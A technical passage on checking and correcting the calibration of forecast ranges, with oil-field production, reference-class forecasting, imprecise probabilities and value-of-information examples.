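All of these splits can test ranges as well as single predictions. Geostatisticians do this with an accuracy plot. They hold out some wells, predict a full distribution for each, and count how many true values fall inside the central 10% range, the central 20% range and so on. Then they plot the observed share against the stated share. The points lie near the diagonal for calibrated forecasts and below it for overconfident ones.

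Modellers should fit the variogram only to the training wells in each fold. Otherwise the held-out wells affect the width of their own predicted ranges. If the wells are clustered and the modellers hold out one at a time, the plot tests the kriging variance only at short distances.

Like a single coverage figure, an accuracy plot can't distinguish ranges that are too narrow from ranges in the wrong place. In this table, errors follow a bell curve, and the faulty forecasts either state two thirds of the true standard deviation or are centred one standard deviation too high:

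| Share of outcomes | Calibrated | Too narrow | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the 50% range | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| Inside the 80% range | 80% | 61% | 60% |
| Inside the 90% range | 90% | 73% | 74% |
| Below P10 | 10% | 20% | 39% |
| Below P50 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| Below P90 | 90% | 80% | 99% |

An accuracy plot shows the first three rows, where the two faults look nearly the same. They can be told apart in the last three rows, so it is worth also plotting the share of outcomes below each percentile.

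### Coverage by distance and by group

The next step is to calculate coverage separately for held-out cases at different distances from the training data. Suppose a model's 80% ranges have these results:

| Distance to nearest training sample | Coverage | Share of test cases | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km | 88% | 70% | 10% |
| 10–50 km | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Over 50 km | 55% | 10% | 60% |

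Coverage is 83% over all test cases, but it falls to 66% when the figure for each distance range is weighted by that range's share of the map. The 66% assumes that coverage depends only on distance and that the distant test cases resemble the distant parts of the map. If no test case is more than 50 kilometres from the training data, the team cannot estimate coverage for the last row, which represents most of its map.

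Test cases can also be grouped by variables other than distance. Lawal and colleagues grouped concrete specimens by age and power-plant hours by humidity, and reported coverage in the worst group. They grouped jet engines into bands of remaining life, because maintenance decisions depend on the engines closest to failure. They counted a group only if it had at least 15 test cases.

Even a calibrated model can look miscalibrated in a small group by chance. Suppose calibrated 80% ranges are tested on five groups of 20 independent outcomes. Coverage in the worst group will average about 70%, and there is a 36% chance that at least one group will have coverage of 65% or less. A team should therefore choose its groups before looking at the results, and check any group with poor coverage on new data.

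### Rows or whole engines

The jet-engine data come from a NASA simulation in which engines run until they fail. Each row describes one engine at one cycle of operation, and the model predicts how many cycles remain. Each engine contributes many rows, which resemble each other.

Lawal and colleagues calibrated four conformal methods in two ways. In one, they set aside whole engines to measure the errors. In the other, they picked rows at random, so the same engine could supply both training and calibration rows. They then tested the 95% ranges on new engines with the same kind of fault:

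| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random rows | Worst group, whole engines | Worst group, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Conformal quantiles | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Weighted quantiles | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% |

Another cycle of an engine in the training data is easier to predict than a cycle of a new engine. The errors on random rows were therefore too small, and the ranges were 10–30% narrower. The conformal guarantee did not apply because the calibration rows were not exchangeable with rows from new engines.

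This happened without any distribution shift, and a test on random rows would not have revealed it because those rows would have been just as easy. The same precaution applies to any data with repeated measurements. If the model will predict production from new oil fields, for example, each field's monthly figures should all be in the training set or all in the test set.

### How many outcomes are enough

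Suppose a company has given 80% ranges for ten fields, and six outcomes fell inside. A calibrated forecaster would average eight, but would get six or fewer 12% of the time and five or fewer 3% of the time, so six is weak evidence of poor calibration. A good result is equally weak evidence of good calibration, because a forecaster whose 80% ranges really cover only 60% of outcomes would still get seven or more 38% of the time.

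The number of outcomes needed depends on how large a fault the test should detect. Suppose a team accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose true coverage is *q*. For 80% ranges, it needs about

*n* = [(1.645 √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (0.8 − *q*)]²

independent outcomes:

| True coverage of the "80%" ranges | Outcomes needed |
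|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 75% | 418 |

The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of outcomes needed when that number is small. Halving the gap between true and stated coverage roughly quadruples the number needed. Severe overconfidence is therefore fairly easy to detect, but modest overconfidence could go undetected for decades in an industry that completes a few projects a year.

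In the first Norwegian study, 10 of 32 outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges. Calibrated ranges would contain 25.6 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of √(32 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.26. The observed count is almost seven standard deviations below that average. If the fields were independent, calibrated ranges would contain 10 or fewer outcomes about three times in a billion.

Outcomes often aren't independent, because forecasters use the same methods and the same unexpected events affect neighbouring places. If outcomes come in groups of *m* and hits within a group have correlation *ρ*, the effective number of outcomes is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, ten outcomes from each of ten engines, with a correlation of 0.3, contain about as much information as 27 independent outcomes. For the Norwegian fields, dependence would have to be very strong to change the conclusion.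 Even if the 32 fields counted as only eight independent ones, the result would still be about three and a half standard deviations too low.

A single undeveloped field provides far less validation data. A team with four wells can hold out each one in turn and get four outcomes. If these outcomes were independent, all four would fall inside their 80% ranges 41% of the time with calibrated ranges, and 13% of the time with a true coverage of 60%. Finding all four inside would therefore favour calibration over 60% coverage by only about three to one. The outcomes aren't fully independent, because the folds share most of their training wells. They also come from the places where the company chose to drill, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the field.

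## Correcting new forecasts from the record of old ones

Four wells are too few to tell whether the forecast for one field is calibrated, but oil companies have forecast many other fields. If those forecasts were typically 20% too high, the next one probably is too. Recalibration uses these errors to correct a new forecast. Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar projects turned out and gives less weight to the details of the new one.

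### From past projects to a new range

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out the original procedure, using the example of a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a book. The publisher chooses a class of similar books, finds the average and spread of their sales, and makes an intuitive estimate for the new book. The publisher then judges how well such estimates predict sales, expressed as a correlation *ρ*, and moves the estimate towards the class average:

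corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (estimate − class average).

If similar books sell 4,000 copies on average, the publisher expects 12,000 and *ρ* is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. Under standard assumptions, the range for the new book should be √(1 − *ρ*²) times as wide as the range for similar books, or 80% as wide here. Even a fairly good forecaster should therefore give a range nearly as wide as the spread of past outcomes.

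Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested the procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presented the first practical use, for the cost of large transport projects. Planners now often apply a simpler version based on ratios:

1. Collect past forecasts made at the same stage as the new one, with their outcomes.
2. Divide each outcome by its forecast.
3. Find the average ratio, and the ratios that cut off the lowest and highest tenth.
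4. Multiply the new forecast by these three numbers.

Suppose ten past fields produced 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 times their forecasts. The average ratio is 0.75, with one field in ten below 0.3 and one in ten above 1.2. Applying these ratios to a new forecast of 100 million barrels gives a corrected forecast of 75 million, with a range of 30 to 120 million. With only ten past fields, such a range would contain about 73% of new outcomes on average, even if the new fields resemble the old ones. Using the lowest and highest ratios, 0.2 and 1.3, would raise that to 82%, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction.

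If past forecasts had ranges, a team can relabel the percentiles of a new forecast according to how often past outcomes fell below each end. *Measuring and Improving the Reliability of Probabilistic Assessments in Petroleum Engineering* (Alarfaj, 2018) gives the example of an assessor who puts a project's 10th percentile value (P10) at $80 million and its 90th (P90) at $120 million. In the past, 42% of outcomes fell below this assessor's P10 and 83% fell below the P90. The correction therefore treats the two new figures as the 42nd and 83rd percentiles and fits a bell curve through them, which gives a P10 to P90 range of $43 million to $131 million. Someone who knew only that 41% of past outcomes fell within the assessor's ranges, and assumed that the rest were split equally above and below, would get $52 million to $148 million. That range is wider than the original but still centred on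 $100 million, so it doesn't correct the assessor's tendency to forecast too high.

### Three corrections for Norwegian fields

Nesvold and Bratvold tried three corrections on their 71 Norwegian fields, whose forecasts were optimistic and overconfident. One multiplies the company's mean forecast by three separate factors to get a new P10, mean and P90. Another multiplies the company's P10, mean and P90 by a separate factor each. They chose the factors for each production year so that actual production equalled the corrected mean on average, with about a tenth of fields below the corrected P10 and about a tenth above the corrected P90.

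The remaining correction replaces the company's production profile with one based on 19 abandoned Norwegian fields. Nesvold and Bratvold rescaled each field's production history to the same lifetime and total. For a new field, they average these curves, giving more weight to fields of similar size, and stretch the result to the expected lifetime. They then multiply it by the total volume the company expects to recover. The P10 and P90 are 0.4 and 1.6 times this profile.

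Here are the factors for cumulative production:

| Production year | Mean to P10 | Mean to mean | Mean to P90 | P10 to P10 | P90 to P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

In years two to five, the correction factor for the mean has a 90% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 0.9. The companies' P90 was about right in years three to five, but their P10 was more than double what it should have been.

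Suppose a company forecasts that a field will produce 100 million barrels in its first four years, with a range of 80 to 120 million, and 300 million over its life. Suppose also that in the profile from the abandoned fields, 27% of the oil comes in the first four years.

| Four-year forecast (million barrels) | P10 | Mean | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Factors applied to the mean | 31 | 79 | 113 |
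| Factors applied to all three figures | 34 | 79 | 119 |
| Reference profile | 32 | 81 | 130 |

Each corrected range is more than twice as wide as the company's. Both sets of factors give ranges that extend further below the mean than above it, possibly because pipes and processing equipment limit how much a good field can produce. The factors don't apply to a field's total lifetime production, so they can't correct a forecast such as the 350 to 650 million barrels for Wisting.

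### How well the corrections held up

Nesvold and Bratvold tested the corrections by cross-validation with ten random folds. All three corrections removed the optimism on average, and the ranges were no longer too narrow. They also scored the forecasts on a scale where the reference profile gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. The companies' own forecasts scored below zero in every year up to the tenth, and the two sets of factors scored only slightly above zero.

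The companies' P10 and P90 added almost nothing, since correcting all three figures scored about the same as working from the mean alone. *The Outside View* (2020), a master's thesis on 51 Norwegian fields, found that correcting all three did worse. The two sets of fields probably overlap, so this is not independent confirmation, and a small benefit would be hard to detect with so few fields. Still, when a company gave one field a wider range than another, the difference seems to have been little help in predicting which forecast would miss by more.

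Nesvold and Bratvold conclude that forecasts based only on past data "by far" outperform the industry's expensive methods. That overstates the case against geological modelling, because the reference profile still uses the company's expected recovery, which comes from such modelling. The profile replaces only the forecast of how quickly the oil will come out. If the expected total is a third too high, so is every figure in the reference forecast. The factors of 0.4 and 1.6 were the same for all fields. If Nesvold and Bratvold chose them after looking at the 71 fields, some of the reference range's good coverage came from fitting the factors to those fields.

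They also ran a harder test, learning the factors from fields that started production by 2013 and applying them to fields that started from 2014 to 2020. The corrections still reduced the overconfidence considerably, but average production was well below the corrected mean, and too many fields fell below the corrected P10. The reference profile was also too optimistic for these fields. This had not shown up with random folds because they mix early and late fields. Field size mattered less, because factors learned from small fields worked well on large ones.

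Recalibration is vulnerable to distribution shift, like any other model, and it adjusts slowly. A typical Norwegian field takes about three years to go from approval to first oil, and a four-year outcome takes another four. A correction factor learned today therefore reflects forecasts made at least seven years ago. Forecasters may also respond to the correction. A team that expects managers to take 20% off its forecast can add 25% beforehand, which cancels the correction.

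The P10 factors are especially unreliable because they depend on a few of the worst fields. The P10 factor applied to the mean forecast jumps from 0.28 in year five to 0.54 in year six, probably in part because Nesvold and Bratvold counted two fields that never produced successfully as zero, but only for the first five years. If a field's cumulative mean forecast rises by less than 10% between years four and five, its corrected P10 falls, which is impossible for cumulative production. Smoothing the factors across years would help.

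Results from other industries are mostly favourable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies, and in most of the comparisons it describes, the method improved cost forecasts. Icelandic road planners had little to gain because their forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of a large Danish public project found no improvement. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

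### Learning from quicker outcomes

Weather forecasters give well-calibrated temperature ranges. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to recurring weather patterns and regular feedback. A daily temperature forecaster gets 365 outcomes a year, whereas Nesvold and Bratvold had 71 fields from 26 years. Seasonal forecasters get far fewer outcomes than daily ones, but Dutton, James and Ross (2013) report that seasonal forecasters can also use a system's past performance to make its new forecasts more reliable.

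Lee, Alvarado and McVay (2005), in *Calibration improves uncertainty quantification in production forecasting*, proposed a similar process for reservoirs. Engineers would update their models frequently or continuously, compare each forecast with what happened, and use the results to rescale later ranges. *Continuous reservoir simulation incorporating uncertainty quantification and real-time data* describes a trial on a live field, where simulations ran day and night and took in new production and pressure data automatically. The trial showed that the process was practical, but not that its ranges were calibrated.

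Alarfaj tested whether short-term errors can correct long-term forecasts, using 197 gas wells in the Barnett shale in Texas. The original forecasts came from curves fitted to each well's first six months of production. After 24 months, there were four options. These are the results for the long-term forecasts from one of the two types of curve:

| Action after 24 months | Coverage of 80% ranges | Outcomes below P50 | Average width |
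|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original forecasts | 65% | 74% | 100 |
| Correct them from short-term errors | 79% | 55% | 130 |
| Refit the curves to 24 months of data | 66% | 60% | 59 |
| Refit and correct | 72% | 39% | 73 |

Refitting made the ranges much narrower but barely changed coverage. Refitting and correcting together overcorrected the middle estimate, because Alarfaj had learned the correction from forecasts based on six months of data, and forecasts based on 24 months had a different bias. Alarfaj fixed this by repeating both steps every six months, each time using the errors of the latest corrected forecasts. This almost always gave the best calibration, with fairly narrow ranges.

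A record long enough to reveal a bias may still be too short to correct it. In Alarfaj's simulations, about ten outcomes were enough to indicate a moderate bias, and two or three were enough to indicate an extreme one. But when he used only ten wells to correct the less biased type of curve, calibration got worse more often than it improved.

The shale wells were also a favourable case because there were many similar wells in one rock formation. Monthly figures from a single oil field share many errors, so they provide much less information about the next field. Continuous recalibration could help the partners at Wisting decide later whether to drill extra wells, but it can't correct the forecast behind the original investment.

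### What to log

*Applying Calibration to Improve Uncertainty Assessment*, a thesis that built a database for tracking forecasts, blames the lack of systematic processes and software for how seldom oil companies check their calibration. A machine-learning team can automate most of this. For each forecast, it should save:

- the full range or distribution, with the quantity, units, percentile convention and date when the outcome is due
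- the model version, its settings and training data, and a copy of the inputs
- the distance from the training data, and whether the model abstained
- the raw forecast, with any statistical correction or human change recorded separately
- the decision that followed
- the outcome when it arrives, how someone measured it, and any change of plan in the meantime, such as extra wells.

If the log mixes raw and corrected forecasts, the team can't tell how much correction the next raw forecast needs. Approval decisions also matter because companies usually see outcomes only for projects they approved. Selection alone can make the forecasts for those projects look too high, so a correction factor learned from them may lower forecasts too much when applied to a full list of candidates before selection.

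When the model changes, errors from the old version may not describe the new one. The team can run the new version on the saved inputs, provided its training data excludes the outcomes it will predict. The team should also keep the scoring scale fixed while it updates the correction. Meteorological Technology International's *Turning forecast verification into a public benchmark* describes a comparison of weather providers that uses a fixed scale and records the scoring version with every archived result. Refitting the scale each year would hide any improvement that all the providers shared.

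### When there is no obvious reference class

A narrow class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases. Suppose the ratios of outcome to forecast have a standard deviation of 0.5 within a class. The average of six closely matched projects then has a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for 60 loosely matched ones. If the true averages of the two classes differ by 0.1, the broad class gives the better estimate, with a typical error of 0.12. If they differ by 0.3, the broad class has a typical error of 0.31 and the narrow class is better. One compromise is to use the broad class but weight the most similar projects more heavily, as in the reference profile for Norwegian fields.

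If even a broad class seems to be missing, predicting a different quantity may help. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the development costs of two technologies may be impossible to compare, while the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be quite similar. Forecasters can also use a class made up of other kinds of project. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so one proposal that Cantarelli and colleagues describe uses projects of similar novelty and complexity.

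A team that takes a forest model to a new country could likewise check how earlier models performed when they were moved to new countries. Suppose that in five such moves, the errors were 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1 times the models' stated standard deviations. Multiplying the new model's standard deviation by 1.6 would match the middle case. If the next move is like the others, its errors still have a one-in-six chance of being more than 3.1 times the stated standard deviation.

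When several classes are plausible, the team should calculate a range from each and show how much the ranges differ. It can also start its own record by forecasting things it will learn soon. Before drilling another appraisal well, for instance, geologists can write down a P10 and P90 for the porosity and thickness of the reservoir rock there. They will learn both values years before the field first produces oil.

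## Reporting uncertainty and deciding on it

A range that is too narrow leads to worse decisions even if its centre is right. Suppose a company has to choose the size of a processing plant before it knows how much its field will produce. The output follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. Each unit of output that the plant can't handle costs 3, and each unit of unused capacity costs 1.

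One more unit of capacity saves 3 if output exceeds the plant's size and wastes 1 if it doesn't. The expected saving and expected waste are equal at the 75th percentile of output, so the best size is 100 + 0.674 × 30 = 120, with an expected cost of 38.1. A company that believes the standard deviation is 10 rather than 30 builds for 107 and pays 42.3 on average, 11% more.

The damage depends on which mistake is more expensive, and on whether the forecast is also optimistic:

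| Belief about output | Size if shortage costs 3, excess 1 | Expected cost | Size if shortage costs 1, excess 3 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 30 (correct) | 120 | 38.1 | 80 | 38.1 |
| 100 ± 10 | 107 | 42.3 | 93 | 42.3 |
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 47.9 | 100 | 47.9 |
| 120 ± 10 | 127 | 39.0 | 113 | 65.7 |

Optimism and overconfidence nearly cancel out when a shortage costs the company more than unused capacity, but they add up when unused capacity costs more, and the company then pays 72% more than it needs to.

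Overconfidence distorts the budget much more than it distorts the plant's size. The company that believes in 100 ± 10 expects a cost of 12.7, less than a third of what it will pay on average. Duane McVay, a petroleum engineer writing for SPE, cites modelling in which typical levels of overconfidence and optimism made portfolios fall 30–35% short of their estimated value. He also cites a finding that the average oil and gas development over 15 years delivered only 60% of the value promised at approval. These shortfalls overstate how much more companies would have earned with better forecasts, because some of the promised value was never attainable.

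A planner with only a range can prepare for the worst case within it. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that if a range contains the outcome with 80% probability, the result will be no worse than that worst case with at least 80% probability. For the plant, the correct 80% range is 62 to 138. The size with the smallest worst-case cost is 119, and that cost is 58. The overconfident range of 87 to 113 gives a size of 106 and a worst-case cost of 19, but the actual cost stays within 19 only 33% of the time.

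### When no single distribution is defensible

Suppose one team of geologists forecasts a mean output of 90 and another forecasts 110, both with a standard deviation of 30, and nobody can say which team is more credible. We can represent this uncertainty with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with the evidence. If the set includes every mean from 90 to 110, the best plant size can be anything from 110 to 130 when shortage costs 3.

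A probability box, or p-box, gives a lower and an upper bound for the cumulative probability at every value:

*F*_low(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*_high(*x*).

In this case, the probability that output stays below 120 is between 63% and 84%. A p-box is easy to draw, but it also includes distributions that nobody proposed, such as one that follows the upper bound at low outputs and the lower bound at high ones. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) points out that expected values can therefore vary more within the box than within the credal set it came from.

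In *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data*, Chen and Ferson (2026) use p-boxes for extrapolation. They measure how far a model's predictions are from the outcomes in a calibration set, and fit upper and lower curves to this error as a function of the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. They use the upper curve beyond the edge of the training data. The p-box then includes every distribution within that error of the model's prediction.

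They trained on the cases nearest the centre of each of eight data sets and tested on more distant ones. Every p-box prediction contained the outcome, for familiar and unfamiliar cases alike. The table gives the average gap between the two bounds, as a multiple of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the data, for five of the eight:

| Quantity predicted | Gap, familiar cases | Gap, unfamiliar cases | Coverage of an approximate Bayesian network, unfamiliar cases |
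|---|---|---|---|
| Drag on a yacht's hull | 0.7 | 1.2 | 89% |
| Heating needs of a building | 3.3 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Concrete strength | 2.5 | 13 | 99% |
| Power-plant output | 65 | 75 | 100% |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 235 | 242 | 100% |

A gap 242 times the spread of the data is effectively an abstention. Even on familiar cases, most of the boxes were wider than the data. The Bayesian network already covered nearly everything, and Chen and Ferson do not report how wide its ranges were, so it is hard to tell how much the extra width helped. Coverage beyond the data also depends on the fitted curve still holding there. The yacht result is the most encouraging, because the box covered every case with a gap only slightly wider than the data.

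Another way to get a credal set is to keep the whole range of an ensemble's predictions instead of averaging them. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* tests whether this identifies the places where more drilling would change a model's predictions most. The mineral deposits were simulated, so the researchers could retrain the model on new drilling results and measure the change. With two to five ensemble members, the width of the credal set ranked places slightly better than the usual Bayesian measure, by 0.06 to 0.07 in rank correlation. The advantage disappeared at around ten members and reversed at 40.

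The advantage did not grow when the researchers cut the data from 500 samples to 100. A credal set of this kind therefore makes up for having few models but not for a lack of data. Like any measure of an ensemble's spread, it also misses errors that all members share.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the credal set wider where there are few similar training cases. In one test, a simulated car can take a shortcut through three hazardous cells, where it crashes on about 27% of drives, or a longer safe route. If the data contain *k* visits to a cell and no crash, the best single estimate of the crash probability is zero. The credal set keeps every probability *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*k* is at least a threshold α. With α = 0.05, five visits without a crash allow probabilities up to 45%, and 50 visits allow up to 6%.

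A cautious agent that used the single estimate took the shortcut as long as its data contained no crashes. The agent with the credal set never crashed, however few visits the data contained. It gave up some average reward, because the shortcut has a higher average reward even with the crashes counted.

### Choosing with a set of distributions

A company with a credal set still has to build something or walk away. Suppose a field is either good or poor, and the geologists can agree only that the chance of a good field is between 30% and 60%. These are invented values in billions of kroner:

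| Action | Good field | Poor field | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 20 | −10 | −1 | 8 |
| Small plant | 8 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Bayesian weights the possible probabilities, averages them, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. An average of 45% gives the large plant an expected value of 3.5 and the small one 2.5. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that even models that keep a distribution over distributions usually average it into a single one to make a decision. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) calls this ambiguity neutrality, because the decision-maker acts as if there had only been one possible distribution.

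Other rules work with the set directly. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares most of those below, and Iskandar adds minimax regret:

| Rule | What it selects | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The highest worst-case expected value | Small plant |
| Γ-maximax | The highest best-case expected value | Large plant |
| Minimax regret | The smallest worst-case loss compared with the best action at each probability | Large plant |
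| E-admissibility | Every action that is best for at least one probability | Either plant |
| Maximality | Every action that no other action beats at all probabilities | Either plant |
| Interval dominance | Every action whose best case is at least as good as every other action's worst case | Either plant |

The last three rules often leave several actions, but they leave fewer as the evidence improves. In an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, Troffaes finds that they keep three, four and five bets respectively. Γ-maximin usually picks a single action even in complete ignorance, and an extreme distribution in the set can determine its choice.

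*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that no such rule is satisfactory. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, so taking both earns a certain $5. If your probability of rain is anywhere from 10% to 80%, the expected value of each bet alone could be positive or negative. Γ-maximin, applied to one bet at a time, rejects both, and you miss the $5. Elga considers using the midpoint of the range, 45%, but objects that there is then no reason to have a range.

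The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes several replies. Some philosophers pointed out that certain rules do forbid refusing both bets, which Elga later acknowledged. Others hold that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. Γ-maximin accepts the two bets when they are evaluated as a package, which gives a company a practical reason to evaluate a whole plan.

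A very wide set of probabilities can also make learning impossible. If the geologists allowed every probability from 0% to 100%, an encouraging well would leave that range unchanged, because evidence cannot move a probability of 0% or 100%. If they started from 30–60%, an encouraging reading from a well that is right 80% of the time would move the range to 63–86%.

Bayesians are right that choosing between the two plants implies some view of the odds, but the set of probabilities is still useful for testing that choice. Withdrawing is not the best option under any probability in the set, so the geologists can stop arguing about it. The large plant is better than the small one only if the chance of a good field exceeds 40%, so further work should aim to find out whether it does.

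### What happens after an abstention

The weighted conformal method abstained on nearly every case in the engineering tests that required true extrapolation. A team that uses such a method has to decide in advance what to do when it abstains. Simeone treats abstention as one of the available actions, which may pass the case to a human. The team can score an abstention with a fixed penalty or by the result of the final decision. Scoring by the result is more informative if the model often abstains, because the quality of the decisions then depends mostly on whoever takes over.

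Referring the case to an expert makes sense if the expert has information the model lacks, such as how similar sandstones behaved elsewhere. The expert's range needs the same scrutiny as the model's, since the groups in the FluidFlower study were overconfident too.

Some actions are acceptable whatever the answer is. On the first snowy day, for example, the commuter can take the train. Simeone calls such actions "safe" if they guarantee a certain result in every state compatible with the observations, though they give up the best possible result. A company can also keep a decision reversible by leasing a production ship instead of building one, if the lease allows early return. Leasing may cost more per barrel, so the company should compare the extra cost with what it would lose if it built the wrong ship.

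Gathering more data is worthwhile only if the data could change the decision, and the company can calculate the most it should pay for that data.

### What one more well is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from having the information first. For data *Y* and actions *a*, it is

E[max over *a* of E(value of *a* | *Y*)] − max over *a* of E(value of *a*).

The usual criterion for choosing what to measure is to maximise this value minus the cost of measuring (*The Last Expectation*, 2026). The result is in money. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to decisions about a continuous quantity, such as the size of a plant.

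For the plant at the start of this section, a study that reduced the standard deviation from 30 to 15 would halve the expected cost, so it would be worth 19. A company that believes the standard deviation is already 10 would value even perfect knowledge at only 12.7, so it would turn down the study at a price of 15. Overconfident companies are therefore also less likely to buy the studies that would correct their overconfidence.

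Now suppose the company with the good or poor field can drill another well for 1 billion kroner. The well gives an encouraging reading at 80% of good fields and 20% of poor ones. If the chance of a good field is 45%, the calculation is:

| Reading | Probability | Chance of a good field | Best action | Expected value (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 47% | 77% | Large plant | 13.0 |
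| Discouraging | 53% | 17% | Withdraw | 0 |

The expected value with the well is 0.47 × 13.0 = 6.1 billion. Without it, the best action is the large plant, worth 3.5 billion. The well is therefore worth 2.6 billion, or 1.6 billion after its cost.

This calculation again uses a single probability. Iskandar recommends repeating it for every distribution in the credal set and comparing the lowest and highest values with the cost. For probabilities between 30% and 60%, the well is worth at least 1.1 billion and at most 3.2 billion, so the company should drill whichever probability is right. If the well cost 1.5 billion, the decision would depend on the probability. Checking only the two ends of the range would give 2.4 and 1.1 billion and miss the highest value, which occurs at 40%, where the two plants are equally good.

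The value under a rule such as Γ-maximin has to be calculated separately. In this example it is 2.4 billion, which is inside the range, but it can also fall outside. Iskandar gives an example where perfect information is worth 2 under Γ-maximin but at most 1 under any single distribution in the set. A company that acts on the worst case should therefore compute the value with Γ-maximin.

The well's value depends heavily on how reliable its reading is. At a 45% chance of a good field, a well whose reading is right only 60% of the time would be worth about 0.5 billion, which is less than it costs. Another well beside the existing ones may be that uninformative, while one in an undrilled sandstone could show whether the field is good. A team that is already 75% sure of a good field gains nothing from the well, because it would build the large plant even after a discouraging reading.

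### Building in stages

A company can also learn from the first stage of a development. *Optimizing Information Asset Investment Strategies in the Exploratory Phase* (2025) describes exploration as a sequence of options to acquire, drill and develop, and notes that an ordinary discounted cash-flow calculation leaves out the value of being able to change plans. *A two-stage stochastic programming framework for oil and gas exploration well portfolio* (2026) applies similar thinking to a set of wells, weighing projects that could pay a lot but lose money if drilling fails against appraisal projects with a smaller but steadier return.

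Suppose the company can build the small plant and expand it if the field proves good. Building twice is expensive, so a good field is worth 15 billion instead of 20, while a poor one still loses 2 billion. The expected value of this staged plan is 3.1 billion at a 30% chance of a good field and 8.2 billion at 60%. The plan is better than every other action at every probability in the set, so every rule in the table except interval dominance selects it alone. Interval dominance still keeps the two plants, because their highest expected values (8 and 4 billion) are above the staged plan's lowest (3.1 billion).

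At 45%, staging also reduces the value of the well from 2.6 to 0.9 billion, because the company will learn much the same thing from the first stage. The well is then worth slightly less than it costs. The company should therefore compare wells and staged designs together. Staging doesn't help if early production doesn't reveal the quality of the field, or if the main cost, such as an offshore platform, must be paid before production starts.

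### What a report should contain

The decision on the plant depended on the 75th percentile, which a P10–P90 range doesn't give. A report should include the full distribution, or at least the percentiles used in the decision. If no single distribution is defensible, the report should give results for each plausible one and show where the preferred action changes.

Readers also need to know where the range came from. These entries are for an invented field:

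| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Oil recovered by the end of 2060 with 20 wells, in million barrels. P10 is the low value. |
| Data support | Four wells, all in the northern sandstone. 60% of the estimated volume is more than 2 km from any well. |
| What was varied | Porosity, permeability and fault positions. All models use the same seismic interpretation. |
| Validation design | Tested on 25 developed fields, each left out of the training data as a whole. None is as shallow as this one. |
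| Past coverage | 12 of the 25 outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges, 10 below and 3 above. |
| When the range is void | A new well finds no oil in the southern sandstone, the number of wells changes, or the partners have not decided by the end of 2027. |

The entry on past coverage would be a reason to distrust the 80% range even if everything else looked good. If the team has applied a correction factor, the report should show the forecast before and after the correction. McVay recommends charting the share of past outcomes that fell below each stated percentile, so that decision-makers can adjust the forecasts themselves if earlier ones were unreliable.

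To counter the incentive to inflate forecasts, McVay also proposes that annual reviews and pay depend partly on people's calibration across many forecasts. Judging them on single projects would encourage too much caution, and the company would miss good opportunities.

The conditions that void a range should be ones someone can observe before the money is spent. "If the geology differs from the model" is too vague, because nobody will know when it has happened. Each condition also needs a person to check it and an agreed response, such as drilling another well or postponing the decision. Otherwise the old range is likely to stay in the budget after the evidence has stopped supporting it.
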